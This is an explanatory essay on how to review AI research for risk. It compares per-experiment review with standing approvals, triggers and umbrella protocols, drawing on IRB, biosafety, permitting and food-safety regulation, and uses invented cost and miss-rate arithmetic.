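# Standing Program Approval and Per-Experiment Review in AI Research

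## What a review can approve, from one experiment to a whole organization

In research review, someone other than the researcher judges the risks of a piece of work, usually before it starts. Hospitals, universities and biology laboratories have decades of experience with this, and AI research has much less. Anyone who sets up a review system has to choose the unit of review, which is what a single approval covers. It can be one experiment, one study, a whole line of research, or an organization and its procedures.

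The older systems developed around slow work. Researchers in a Hong Kong trial, described in *Can TElemedicine system replace doctor consultations to Achieve non-inferior blood pressure*, plan to follow 365 people for 36 months under one protocol, the written plan of a study. Two ethics committees must agree before the researchers can change the sample size, eligibility rules, aims or methods. Such changes are few. In a Canadian trial of online support for family caregivers, *Digital Peer Support Intervention for Family Caregivers of Individuals With Neuromuscular Disease*, the researchers amended the protocol three times in all.

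In machine learning, AI agents can run hundreds of computing jobs between two meetings of a monthly committee. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents work for 104 hours on improving a small language model. The agents submitted 500 jobs, about 115 a day, and requested 255 full evaluations of the results. Nobody could have listed those jobs in advance, because the agents read earlier results before choosing what to try next.

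### Prior approval and the committees that give it

Prior approval means that researchers may not begin until a reviewer has agreed. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the US Department of Health and Human Services rule for federally supported research on people, widely known as the Common Rule, allows no covered study to start before the institution has certified its approval. The reviewer can approve, refuse or demand changes, and the permission holds only within the limits the reviewer sets. Prior approval lets a reviewer stop a harm before it happens, but it causes delay, and the reviewer has only a plan to go on.

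Under the Common Rule, the reviewer is an institutional review board (IRB) of at least five people. One member must have mainly scientific concerns, another mainly nonscientific ones, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The board asks whether the design keeps risks to participants low, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, whether participants are selected fairly, and whether they consent and keep their privacy. HHS tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. This is a large omission for AI, because a board reviewing a study of volunteers chatting with a new model will ask how the study treats the volunteers, but its remit doesn't cover what the model might later do to everyone else.

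Most machine learning papers involve no volunteers. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, and estimated that about 9% of those from 2021 to 2023 collected data from people. Only about a quarter of that 9% reported an independent ethical review. McKee names Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and Stanford among the organizations that have built review bodies outside the IRB system.

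Work with genetic material goes to a different committee, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets its duties in guidelines whose current version dates from April 2024. An IBC also has at least five members, two of whom must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. It checks how strictly the laboratory must contain the organisms and reviews the facilities, procedures and staff training. Its concern with what might escape the laboratory is closer to the usual worry about dangerous AI research than an IRB's concern with protecting the people in a study. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) put forward a draft policy that would replace the guidelines.

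### The units, from smallest to largest

A reviewer of a **single experiment** sees one procedure, its materials and its purpose. For example, the local committee and NIH must both approve an experiment that clones genes for extremely potent toxins before work begins. The decision lasts as long as the experiment. The reviewer can easily miss the sequence, since ten experiments may each look harmless but add up to something no one would have approved as a whole.

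A reviewer of a **protocol** sees the study's question, methods, participants and safeguards, but not its individual sessions. The committees in Hong Kong, for example, do not rule on each visit by each of the 365 patients. Approving a protocol, the traditional unit of review in medicine, therefore permits many separate acts. Approval can last for years. A Mexican ethics committee gave three years' approval to the pilot study in *Feasibility and preliminary effectiveness of the Individual Placement and Support (IPS) model*, which concerns people with serious mental illness. Under the Common Rule, research that needs full-board review normally returns to the board at least once a year.

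The next kind of approval covers a **template**, or group of similar studies, such as an umbrella protocol. The reviewer sees a common design and a list of permitted variations, and may never see the later studies based on them. Two trials of the drug semaglutide in Alzheimer's disease suggest why this can be sensible. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* reports that they enrolled 1,855 and 1,953 people under identical designs, except that one also admitted patients with significant disease of the small blood vessels in the brain. A reviewer who understood the first trial would have had one real question left about the second. A template's approval lasts until its end date, or until someone wants a variation that is not on the list.

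A **research program** is a line of work with shared aims and methods, such as a laboratory's effort to make models better at mathematics. The reviewer can see what the researchers intend and the limits they accept, but not most of the experiments, because the researchers have not thought of them yet. A program also has no natural end, so someone has to set an expiration date for the approval.

A **site** is a place, such as a laboratory, a hospital or a computing cluster. Its reviewer sees the equipment, security and trained staff, but not which questions people will pursue there. Approval of a site makes sense as long as the place and its staff stay roughly the same, so someone has to check whether they have changed. NIH includes this check in its review of projects, and requires laboratories that do certain higher-risk work to appoint a safety officer who inspects them periodically.

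The largest unit a review can approve is the **organization**. In the United States, an institution that does federally funded research on people files an institutional assurance, a written promise to follow the rules. The *Federalwide Assurance Instructions* from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) list what the form includes: the institution's name and component parts, two responsible officials, and a commitment to use only registered IRBs. The form doesn't describe any studies. The approval lasts five years. The institution must update it within 90 days if its legal name or either official changes, but a move into an entirely new kind of human research isn't listed as a reason to update.

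As the unit under review grows from one experiment to a whole organization, the reviewer learns less about the work and more about the people and rules around it. That may be a good trade for routine work by reliable people, but it is a bad one if the danger lies in a single unusual experiment.

### Standing approval, and the way out of it

A standing approval is one decision that permits many later experiments within stated limits and for a stated time. Per-experiment review instead requires a separate decision on each experiment before it starts. Reviewers can grant standing approval to a protocol, template, program, site or organization, and these approvals differ mainly in how much work they permit.

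The scope of an approval is its written limits on which work, people, places, methods and dates it covers. Machine learning engineers already write similar limits for their own purposes. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent improves a model by running experiments under a written research plan. The plan names the data and the main measure of success, caps how many experiments run at once, and sets a budget in hours. Engineers can also list changes the agent must avoid. No safety reviewer signs the plan, and its limits protect budgets and product requirements. Still, it shows that people can write a scope for work before anyone knows the individual steps.

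No scope will fit every case, so a standing approval needs triggers. A trigger is a stated fact about an experiment that moves it from the standing approval to case review, a step called referral. For example, NIH lets researchers grow up to two-thirds of a virus's genome in cell cultures at the lowest containment level, and they only need to notify the committee when they begin. If the cells contain a "helper system", which can supply what the defective virus lacks, the experiment moves to a stricter category and needs approval in advance. This trigger works because researchers can establish whether the cells contain a helper system before they start. "Unusually risky" would be a much worse trigger, because researchers would interpret it differently and those in a hurry would interpret it leniently.

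### What, who and when

Debates about research review tend to conflate three questions: what the decision covers (the unit), who makes it (a regulator, a committee, or the researcher), and when it is made (before, during, or after the work).

Different reviewers in the same system can approve units of different sizes. OHRP approves an institution once every five years, and an IRB inside that institution still reviews each protocol that the rules do not exempt.

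The timing of review also varies. For the virus experiments without a helper system, the researcher files a registration, a short description of the work, on the day the work starts. The committee reviews each experiment later, without holding it up. The researcher also makes the first judgment about which category the experiment belongs to. Other checks come during the work, such as an IRB's yearly review, or after something goes wrong. NIH asks for reports of significant accidents and violations within 30 days.

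A proposal to give AI laboratories standing approval is incomplete until it specifies who grants the approval and who monitors the work afterwards. The unit of approval is the same whether a company approves its own research program or a regulator does, but few people would find the two approvals equally reassuring.

### What counts as an experiment in machine learning

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) describes the field's routine as a loop of changing the code, launching an experiment, reading the result, and choosing the next move. The word "experiment" can refer to several parts of that loop.

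The smallest unit a review can approve is a run, one execution of a training program with fixed settings. A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in those settings. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes a sweep over learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) and batch size (how much data each step uses), repeated for many model sizes. The researchers widened each grid of settings until the best result was no longer at its edge, so they could not have known the number of runs when they began. An evaluation is a test of a model, for instance on a set of mathematics problems. A study is everything done to answer one question, and usually becomes one paper.

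A single study can include thousands of training runs. Scaling laws, for example, are formulas that researchers fit to many smaller runs to predict how larger ones will behave. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) lists papers that used anywhere from three to 80 training runs for each formula. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports more than 450 runs in one study and attributes the number to the many controlled comparisons needed to separate several variables. For *Predictable Scale* (2025), researchers trained models in 3,700 configurations. If a review takes one hour, reviewing that last project as a single study would take an hour, or perhaps a day if the reviewer is careful, while reviewing every run would take about two years of full-time work, nearly all of it spent on models that differ from others in the study by only a setting or two.

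Published totals also tend to understate actual use. The GPU time reported in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) excludes exploratory, failed and auxiliary runs that do not appear in the paper. A rule based on the number of runs would need to specify whether crashed runs count.

A rule written per run would treat all runs alike, even though they can use very different amounts of compute. The 3,700 configurations in *Predictable Scale* used close to a million hours of GPU time, roughly 270 hours each. In one task, Ning and colleagues asked their agents to speed up an image classifier that already trained in under half a minute.

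All this favors approving larger units, and automation strengthens the case. On another task, ten of the agents that Ning and colleagues used completed about 18 trials an hour. Earlier versions of Athanor required approval for each experiment, but Zhou and colleagues dropped the requirement because, in their experience, it held back stronger agents more than it helped them. This is weak evidence about safety review, since the approval was a research tool's feature for organizing work and they report no controlled comparison. But it suggests that a check on every run will be among the first things a research team wants to remove.

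But reviewers who approve a large unit of machine learning work can miss more than the scaling studies suggest. Runs in a sweep are designed to resemble one another, but runs by agents that rewrite their own training code need not. By a strict count, 157 of the 1,197 trials in the three main experiments by Ning and colleagues dealt with the model's architecture, which goes well beyond adjusting a setting. Those changes were harmless, and a reviewer who had approved the campaign at the start would have missed nothing important. In a campaign on a more dangerous subject, the one run that mattered could be number 400, and its design might not exist until run 399 had finished. The practical problem is to find a unit of review that would still let reviewers catch that run without overburdening them or the researchers.

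## The argument for standing approval and its four premises

Reviewers have only so many hours, and most machine learning experiments are too routine to deserve many of them. The argument for standing approval is that reviewers should decide once about the routine work and spend the time they save on the few experiments that could do serious harm. In steps, it goes like this:

1. The experiments that the approval covers are alike in risk.
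2. Reviewers can recognize the dangerous ones in advance by stated features, which become the triggers.
3. The holder (the team or organization that has the approval) applies its limits competently and honestly.
4. Someone revises the approval when the work changes.
5. So a standing approval protects people about as well as case review does, and costs much less.

Whether the conclusion holds depends partly on whether "case review" means careful or hurried review. A board with unlimited time would nearly always do better by reading everything closely. But real boards have limited time, and one that insists on seeing everything may end up skimming. Standing approval could easily be worse than careful case review but still better than hurried review.

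### Deciding once instead of every time

Standing approval saves work by settling questions early. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how to write laws, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, from standards, whose content officials or courts fill in afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The rule takes more work to write because someone has to determine the right speed beforehand, but under the standard someone has to determine it again in every case. Rules therefore tend to save work overall when the same situation comes up often.

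Triggers are rules in this sense. A board that judges whether each experiment is acceptably safe is applying something closer to a standard, although it does so before the work starts. If reviewers need 80 hours to write a standing approval and six hours to review one experiment, the approval saves them time once it replaces 14 reviews. The ten agents in the study by Ning and colleagues finished more than 14 trials in an hour.

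Rules also lead to mistakes that a sensible person looking at the case would avoid. They prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. Kaplow points out that a law's level of detail is separate from when lawmakers settle its content. A standing approval can have three triggers or 300. More triggers will usually mean fewer missed dangers, but also more time spent checking and more harmless work sent to the board.

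Agencies that issue permits face much the same choice. Biber and Ruhl (2014), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, examined it at length, partly in reply to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had called regulatory permitting a "racket" for administrative abuse. They argue that general permits can ease many of Epstein's worries. In a shorter version with the same title, Biber and Ruhl (2016) describe specific and general permits as two ends of a spectrum. Under a specific permit, an activity is "prohibited until permitted", and the agency studies one applicant's project and writes terms for it. Under a general permit, the activity is "permitted until prohibited". The agency defines a category of activity without a particular applicant in mind, and anyone whose activity fits may go ahead with little or no paperwork.

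A general permit takes a lot of work at the start. The agency usually has to make findings about the whole category, such as whether the activities are likely to cause significant harm, and it has to consult the public then because there may be no later opportunity. After that, each use takes almost no work. This matters most to small organizations, because finding out which permits they need and filling in the forms takes them about as much work as it takes a large company. A six-hour application would burden a university group with two engineers far more than a frontier AI company.

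Biber and Ruhl also warn about bad reasons for choosing general permits. Regulated parties complain less about them, so an agency under pressure may adopt them and end up weakening its standards. They advise agencies not to choose general permits only because of political resistance. An AI company that wants standing approval because its researchers hate forms has a similar reason, and would still have to show that the experiments are suitable for it.

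### Experiments that are alike

Biber and Ruhl would use a general permit only if the risk of harm is low, both for each instance of the activity and for all of them together, and the instances vary little. They take these conditions from section 404 of the US Clean Water Act, which governs the filling of wetlands and other waters. If the risk and the variation are both high, they recommend specific permits. If only one is high, they recommend something in between, such as a general permit that requires more information from each user.

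The first premise has to be stricter than stated above. The experiments must be alike and, apart from the exceptions that the triggers pick out, not very dangerous. A thousand nearly identical runs that each train a model to design toxins are alike in risk, but nobody should approve them as a group. Umbrella protocols in medicine rely on a similar premise.

Biber and Ruhl reason that reviewing a project separately is worthwhile only if the reviewer can do something useful with the review. If every project in a category would get the same conditions anyway, writing those conditions 500 times helps nobody. In their sympathetic response, *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, Benn and Fewell (2016) call the argument timely but expect individual permits to remain the most effective tool for some kinds of activity.

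This premise is a problem in machine learning because experiments with similar methods can carry very different risks. Two runs might use the same code, starting model and number of GPU hours, but one trains the model on cooking recipes and the other on laboratory protocols for growing viruses. An engineer would describe these as the same experiment with different data. Reviewers should therefore specify the permitted data in the scope. But each such limit reduces the number of experiments the approval covers, and if reviewers add limits until the remaining experiments are truly alike, the approval may cover only about one.

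Another tradition in regulation starts from the assumption that activities differ. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, consider industries in which companies differ too much for one set of technical rules and regulators can't cheaply measure the harm itself. For these industries, they see a strong case for requiring each company to analyze its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow it. The company knows its own machinery better than an inspector does. US food regulators took this approach in the 1990s with a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A meat plant, for example, has to identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, and record whether it stays within those limits.

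Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI systems vary too much and change too fast for regulators to write fixed rules for all of them. They would instead require companies to run their own risk management under outside oversight. They would still allow a few firm rules where a danger and its remedy are both obvious.

Variety among experiments is a reason not to approve them as a category, but it may be a reason to approve an organization's procedures instead. A laboratory whose experiments are too mixed for a general permit could still ask a regulator to approve how it sorts them. The regulator would then mostly be judging whether the laboratory is able and willing to sort them properly.

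### Dangers that someone can list in advance

The best triggers are facts that two people would check the same way. *General Permits*, a critical response to Biber and Ruhl, describes a US Army Corps of Engineers permit for bulkheads, walls that hold back a shoreline. The permit generally covers only bulkheads that are less than 500 feet long, less than about three feet wide, and do not disturb wetlands or marsh. A landowner can check the first two limits with a tape measure. These clear limits didn't settle whether the permit was safe, and at the time the National Wildlife Federation and two river groups were challenging its validity in court.

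Biosafety committees already sort experiments by stated features, and the premise is plausible wherever people understand what makes the work dangerous. The most serious objection is that a list of triggers includes only the dangers people have already thought of, while research is meant to produce unexpected results, some of which may be harmful.

This objection is a little weaker than it looks. A board that reviews every experiment also sees only the plan, so it too will miss a danger that nobody could foresee from the plan. Standing approval does worse on dangers that a thoughtful person would notice when reading the plan but that nobody thought to put on the list. There may be quite a lot of these, because people are often better at spotting a problem in front of them than at listing in advance everything that could go wrong.

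Researchers can also plan around a trigger for review once they know what it is. If approval covers runs only up to a certain amount of compute, a researcher may split a larger run in half, perhaps without any bad intent, because the smaller runs can start today and the larger one would have to wait for a meeting. Reviewers can add up related runs when they apply the limit, but someone then has to decide which runs are related.

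### A holder who applies the limits honestly

Under a standing approval, the holder decides whether anyone else will look at an experiment. Coglianese and Lazer's simple model of a company that has to plan for its own hazards explains why this is uncomfortable. Planning costs the company C. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative. The company learns M only after planning, and beforehand has only an expectation, E(M). If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out to be positive, the company will find and fix hazards without any regulator. They think the most common case is probably the opposite, where neither the planning nor the fixing pays and the regulator has to enforce both.

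Coglianese and Lazer give an example of how enforcement can make a company less willing to look for problems. Suppose that a search of its operations has a 10% chance of turning up an improvement worth $1 million to the company. The search is worth up to $100,000. If it also has a 10% chance of turning up a problem that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company has a reason not to search. A laboratory with a standing approval is in a similar position, because a researcher who examines an experiment closely may find that a trigger applies, which would delay the experiment. Coglianese and Lazer add that the hazards only a company's own experts can spot are often the easiest for the company to hide.

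The early record of HACCP partly supports this worry. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 plants were slightly less than 1% of those the department inspects, so they may not be typical. The department had inspectors in every plant all the time. They could see whether a plant was following its plan, but mostly lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good.

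Even so, the food seems to have become safer. Depending on the product, the department found Salmonella in 10% to 60% fewer samples than before HACCP. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides a better test. In the 1990s, 14 US states began to require factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. Bennear used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those subject to such rules with those that were not. Plants under the rules cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

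This is evidence that companies can do useful work on their own risks when the law requires them to plan. It's less helpful on whether to replace case review, because Bennear compared planning rules with no planning rules. Pollution is also easier to measure than laboratory safety. Factories release chemicals all year and count the pounds, whereas a laboratory may go years without a serious accident and learn nothing about its risks from that record.

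Moreover, the pounds come from the factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also finds strong evidence that pollution prevention programs can change what plants release, but a plant that reports on itself could improve its figures without releasing any less. AI laboratories would report on themselves too. They will probably apply the triggers most faithfully where an outsider could check the answer, for instance from computing logs, and may be less strict about triggers that depend on the researcher's intent.

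A defender of standing approval can fairly reply that case review also relies on honesty, because the board reads a description the researcher wrote. A researcher who would lie on a two-minute checklist would presumably lie on a ten-page form too. But it is harder to write ten misleading pages than to tick the wrong box, and under standing approval an honest researcher who misunderstands a trigger has no second reader to catch the mistake. Regulators who accept an institutional assurance take on this risk for a whole organization at once.

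### Approvals that keep up with the work

A standing approval describes the work as it was when reviewers wrote the approval. General permits under the Clean Water Act last at most five years, and Biber and Ruhl note that an agency can let one lapse, whereas revoking it early may require a public hearing. An expiration date thus puts the burden on the people who want to continue. Five years would be far too long in machine learning, where a laboratory that runs 2,000 experiments a month would run 120,000 under one approval.

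Reviewers may not have time for revisions, even if everyone agrees they are needed. Officials at two of the Department of Agriculture's largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the HACCP plans for their plants. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such delays leave companies either stuck with old plans until the regulator reviews new ones, or working for years under changed plans that nobody has reviewed. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI company's risk plan would need continual updating, and say that good results from this kind of regulation are "never guaranteed".

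Standing approval also deprives the reviewer of information, which may be the best reason to doubt the premise. Biber and Ruhl point out that an agency can learn a good deal about an activity as a whole by combining information from all the applications for specific permits. An agency that issues a general permit with no reporting requirement may not even know who is using it. The reviewer who should revise the approval therefore no longer sees the work, and the researchers who do see it have little reason to ask for new limits. Medical research deals with this partly through rules on amendments, but such rules are less useful when the work changes a little every day and no single change seems worth reporting.

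### An invented laboratory

Some arithmetic shows how these premises trade off against one another. The laboratory in this example is invented, and so are all the numbers.

The laboratory runs 2,000 experiments a month, of which 20 are dangerous. A full review takes six hours and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. Reviewing every experiment would take 12,000 hours each month, or about 75 people working full time, and would miss one dangerous experiment a month on average.

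Suppose the reviewers give the laboratory a standing approval instead. They spend 80 hours a month writing it and keeping it current. Researchers spend two minutes checking each experiment against the triggers, or about 67 hours in all. The triggers flag 18 of the dangerous experiments (90%) and 99 of the 1,980 harmless ones (5%). Full reviews of those 117 experiments take another 702 hours, bringing the total to about 849 hours.

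Two of the 20 dangerous experiments don't trigger a full review. Full reviews miss 5% of the other 18, or 0.9 on average, so the laboratory runs 2.9 dangerous experiments a month.

By comparison, a board that has only 1,000 hours but still reviews every experiment can spend 30 minutes on each. If a half-hour review catches 60% of the dangerous ones, the board misses eight.

| Method | Hours a month | Dangerous experiments missed |
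|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 12,000 | 1.0 |
| Half-hour reading of everything | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| Standing approval with triggers | 849 | 2.9 |

The general formula is short. Let D be the number of dangerous experiments, s the share of them that the triggers flag (their sensitivity), and c the share of flagged ones that a full review catches. An experiment is stopped only if both steps work, so

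misses under standing approval = D × (1 − s × c)

With the numbers above, that is 20 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.9. If q is the share that a quick reading catches, the hurried board misses D × (1 − q). The two methods miss equally many when s × c = q, and therefore when

s = q / c = 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63

The triggers therefore outperform the hurried board if they flag more than about 63% of the dangerous experiments. D cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether the laboratory has two dangerous experiments or 200.

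The threshold depends heavily on q, and 60% is a guess. If a half-hour reading caught 85.5% of the dangerous experiments, the board would do exactly as well as the standing approval. Anyone applying this argument to a real laboratory should measure how much its reviewers catch when they are in a hurry, perhaps by including unannounced test cases among the experiments they review.

The hours have a formula as well. If N is the number of experiments and f is the share of harmless ones that the triggers flag by mistake, then

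hours = 80 + N/30 + 6 × (s × D + f × (N − D))

where N/30 is the two-minute check in hours. Most of the cost turns out to be false alarms. The 99 harmless referrals take 594 of the 849 hours. If the triggers flagged 10% of harmless experiments instead of 5%, the total would rise to about 1,443 hours, well over what the board has. With 1,000 hours, the laboratory can afford to flag at most about 6.3% of its harmless experiments. Reviewers who are nervous about missing something can't just make every trigger broader.

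Full review would still catch 1.9 more dangerous experiments a month than standing approval, but it would take about 11,150 more hours. That is nearly 5,900 hours, or about three years of one person's work, for each additional experiment caught. Few people would spend that long to prevent a miss if the worst likely result were a leaked password, but it would be very little time if the result were an epidemic. The model treats all 20 dangerous experiments as equally bad. If one is vastly worse than the others, a set of triggers should be judged by whether it catches that one.

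The same formula can account for dishonesty and carelessness. If the triggers catch 90% of dangerous experiments when applied properly, but researchers apply them properly to only 70% of those experiments and let the rest through, the real sensitivity is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. Standing approval then has no advantage over the hurried board.

### When the triggers leave out a hazard

The main weakness of the arrangement is that a trigger is a written rule, so when it omits a kind of hazard, it misses that hazard every time. This is easy to miss in the 90% figure, which suggests that triggers fail occasionally and more or less at random.

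Suppose that ten of the 20 dangerous experiments involve a kind of hazard missing from the list, and that none of them happens to set off another trigger. The triggers still flag nine of the other ten, and full review catches 95% of those, or 8.55. The laboratory now goes ahead with about 11.5 dangerous experiments a month, four times as many as before and more than the eight that the hurried board lets through. Standing approval loses its advantage once the omitted kind accounts for about six of the 20.

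The board's workload would not reveal the problem. The board would receive nine fewer referrals than if the list were complete and would spend about 795 hours instead of 849. An administrator looking at the monthly figures might conclude that the standing approval was working especially well.

The error also lasts as long as the approval does. In a year, 120 experiments of the omitted kind would go ahead because of one gap in one document. A board that reads each experiment also makes many mistakes, but if each reading has an independent 60% chance of catching the problem, the board would miss all ten in a given month only about once in 10,000 months. It would probably catch one of the first two or three, and could then look for more.

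Independence is a generous assumption, though, because the same few people read all the experiments, with the same training and blind spots. If none of them has heard of a hazard, case review may also miss it every time. The advantage of case review is that it gives someone a chance to notice something unexpected, and the size of that advantage depends on who is on the board and how tired they are.

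The laboratory could recover some of that chance by using the board's spare hours. If the board has 1,000 hours a month and the standing approval takes 795, it can use the rest to fully review about 34 experiments, chosen at random from those that tripped no trigger. It would then have roughly a one-in-six chance each month of finding an experiment of the omitted kind. Finding one would take about six months on average, and some 60 experiments of that kind would already have gone ahead by then. Choosing the experiments less randomly might help if the reviewers had some idea where to look.

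Once reviewers find an error in a standing approval, they can add a single trigger that applies to every later experiment the approval covers. A board that works case by case has to make sure that each member learns the lesson and remembers it, even at the end of a long afternoon. But errors in a standing approval also repeat across experiments, so much depends on how quickly somebody notices them.

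## Umbrella protocols: approving a group of similar studies

An umbrella protocol is a single approved research plan that covers several similar studies. US universities use them mostly for low-risk work, such as surveys and reviews of medical records, where an IRB would otherwise read many nearly identical applications. They are useful for testing the premise that experiments under a standing approval carry similar risks, because each university has had to decide what counts as similar.

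### One name, two arrangements

The University of Utah and the University of Kentucky use the term "umbrella protocol" for different arrangements. Under Utah's *Exemption Umbrella Protocols*, a researcher can begin a project that fits an approved umbrella after adding the project to a log. Under Kentucky's *Umbrella Protocol for Minimal Risk Record Review Guidance*, revised in July 2026, a researcher must submit each new "sub-study" to the IRB and wait for approval before starting the record review.

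The word "umbrella" is clearest when kept for Utah's arrangement, in which one approval covers later studies. Kentucky's is better described as a template, because reviewers approve a common framework but still review each later study, usually faster. By these definitions, Stanford University's *Non-Medical IRB Umbrella Protocol* and the University of Wisconsin's *Umbrella & Outcomes Protocols* describe umbrellas, while the University of Iowa (2022) and Florida State University's *Umbrella Research Projects* describe templates. Florida State tells researchers that an umbrella project is "not in itself a study".

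A template saves reading time because reviewers have already settled the questions that all the studies share. An umbrella protocol also removes the later review of each study, so it depends much more on the studies being alike.

### Writing the protocol

Iowa gives the most detailed instructions. The lead researcher (the principal investigator, or PI) writes a general hypothesis that sets the bounds for later ones, then lists every location, recruitment method and procedure that a later project might use. The PI attaches a blank tracking log and a blank "abstract form", which each project will fill in with its own question, dates, methods and number of participants. The PI also explains how they will check that each proposal fits the protocol.

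Stanford accepts sample images or videos in place of the full set, and ranges for session length and pay. But it wants to see any survey or interview written for the research, so a study with a new questionnaire may well have to go back to the board. Wisconsin defines similarity most strictly. Studies under one of its umbrella protocols must have the same hypothesis, investigators and data set, and similar designs.

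Umbrella protocols exclude most of the dangerous research. Iowa and Kentucky accept only minimal-risk research, which roughly means research no riskier than daily life or a routine medical exam, and Wisconsin rarely accepts anything else. Florida State excludes health-related interventions. Stanford always requires a separate protocol for research on prisoners. Kentucky lets researchers use AI tools to summarize records, but they must file a separate application to train or test a new AI model, because that goes beyond reviewing records.

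Iowa also excludes a single study run in several planned waves from umbrella protocols. It counts the waves as one study even if the images or procedures differ slightly each time. A sweep of training runs is much like such a study, so by Iowa's reasoning it would need only an ordinary protocol. An umbrella would become relevant when the researchers wanted to ask a new question.

### Adding a study and closing the protocol

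To add a project at Iowa, the project's investigator and the PI sign the abstract form to confirm that the project fits the umbrella protocol. The PI files the form with the IRB as a modification, adds any new team members and updates the log. When the project ends, the PI removes its staff and documents and records the end date and the number of participants. Florida State's process is similar, and its researchers close the whole umbrella once they plan no more sub-studies.

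| University | Before a new study starts | Changes that need approval | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Utah | Log entry; an approved amendment if the staff are new | New investigators or sponsors; anything that alters the exemption category | No expiration; annual reports |
| Stanford University | No separate review if the study fits the approved terms | New populations or procedures, much longer studies, changes to the consent form | Five years, with annual review |
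| University of Wisconsin | A check for fit by the PI or a committee | The same as Stanford, plus a new PI | Until the IRB asks for a new application |
| University of Iowa | A signed abstract form, filed as a modification | Every new sub-project | Usually reviewed every two years |
| Florida State University | An approved modification | Every new or revised sub-study | Generally no expiration |
| University of Kentucky | An approved modification | Every new sub-study; new data sources | Reviewed every year |

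Florida State can do without an expiration date fairly safely, since its board sees each new study. Utah's board doesn't see each one, and relies on the annual reports and an audit within the first two years. Those audits commonly found people working on projects without being on the approved list. Students and medical residents come and go, and someone has to remember to file the amendment. If researchers often overlook a limit as simple as a list of names, they will probably overlook subtler ones.

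Stanford and Wisconsin set no maximum number of studies. Kentucky requires that the number not exceed what the PI can oversee, and its IRB may impose a cap. The oversight requirement would be demanding for anyone who supervises a team of AI agents.

Kentucky's definition of a sub-study would be harder to apply to AI research. Kentucky counts a record review as a sub-study only if it is meant to answer a defined research question, such as one for a publication. Approved staff may browse the records for ideas without filing anything if they follow the privacy rules. This is reasonable for medical records, because browsing them is about as risky as analyzing them. In AI research, the exploratory work may be the most dangerous part. Testing a worrying idea on a powerful model creates the same hazard whether or not it leads to a paper.

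### The same method on different topics

Stanford won't accept an umbrella protocol for studies on many different topics that share only a method, such as surveys. This is probably because reviewers can learn little about a study's risk from its method. A survey about breakfast cereal and a survey about sexual assault can use the same software, recruit the same adults and take the same 20 minutes, but their questions carry different risks.

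An approval for "all fine-tuning experiments" would be this kind of umbrella. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The same code can run on harmless or dangerous data, so a reviewer who approved the method would have approved both.

A version closer to Stanford's rules would cover one team and one topic. It might permit fine-tuning small models on school mathematics, with data from named sources, for internal testing only. Stanford's list of changes that need approval carries over quite well. A new starting model or kind of data would count as a new study population, and giving the model internet access would count as a new procedure.

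Limiting an approval by topic is less effective for model training than for surveys, because training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others, and the researchers may find out only when they test it. The approval would therefore also need some limit on results, such as a rule that the team must stop and go to the board if the model improves at a listed dangerous task.

Utah appears to allow a kind of umbrella protocol that Stanford refuses. One of its examples covers "secondary biomedical data analyses", or reanalysis of existing medical data, without naming a disease. Utah asks that projects under an umbrella have a similar purpose, but it can accept one this broad because every project must fall into the same exemption category or combination of categories. Exemption categories are classes of research that need less oversight under the federal rules. Stanford does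 not let researchers submit an umbrella for exempt review.

A group of studies can satisfy the premise if the studies closely resemble one another or if none of them can do much harm. "All fine-tuning experiments" meets neither condition. "All fine-tuning of models too weak to do serious damage" might meet the second, even if the topics had nothing in common. Someone would then have to decide which models are too weak, and AI laboratories have no federal list of exempt categories to start from.

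AI reviewers could also use Utah's rule that researchers may not put part of a project under an umbrella when the rest belongs under another application. If researchers need to search medical records to find patients for a clinical trial, the search goes under the trial's own application, even though the same search for another purpose could have gone ahead under the umbrella. But if an analysis of old records happens to suggest a new trial, Utah treats the two as separate projects. A similar rule for AI would stop a team from preparing a dangerous experiment through a series of harmless-looking steps under a standing approval, but only if the team had to state the purpose of each step.

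### An umbrella that took 110 days

*The Benefit of an Umbrella Protocol* (Simister, Tse and colleagues, 2024) describes how a research group at the University of California, Davis set up an umbrella protocol. The group studies bone and soft tissue tumors, which are rare, mostly by reviewing patients' charts. The protocol covers observational studies of these patients at one institution. The head of the sarcoma service is the principal investigator, a patient registry helps researchers find suitable cases, and a research team within the department monitors data safety.

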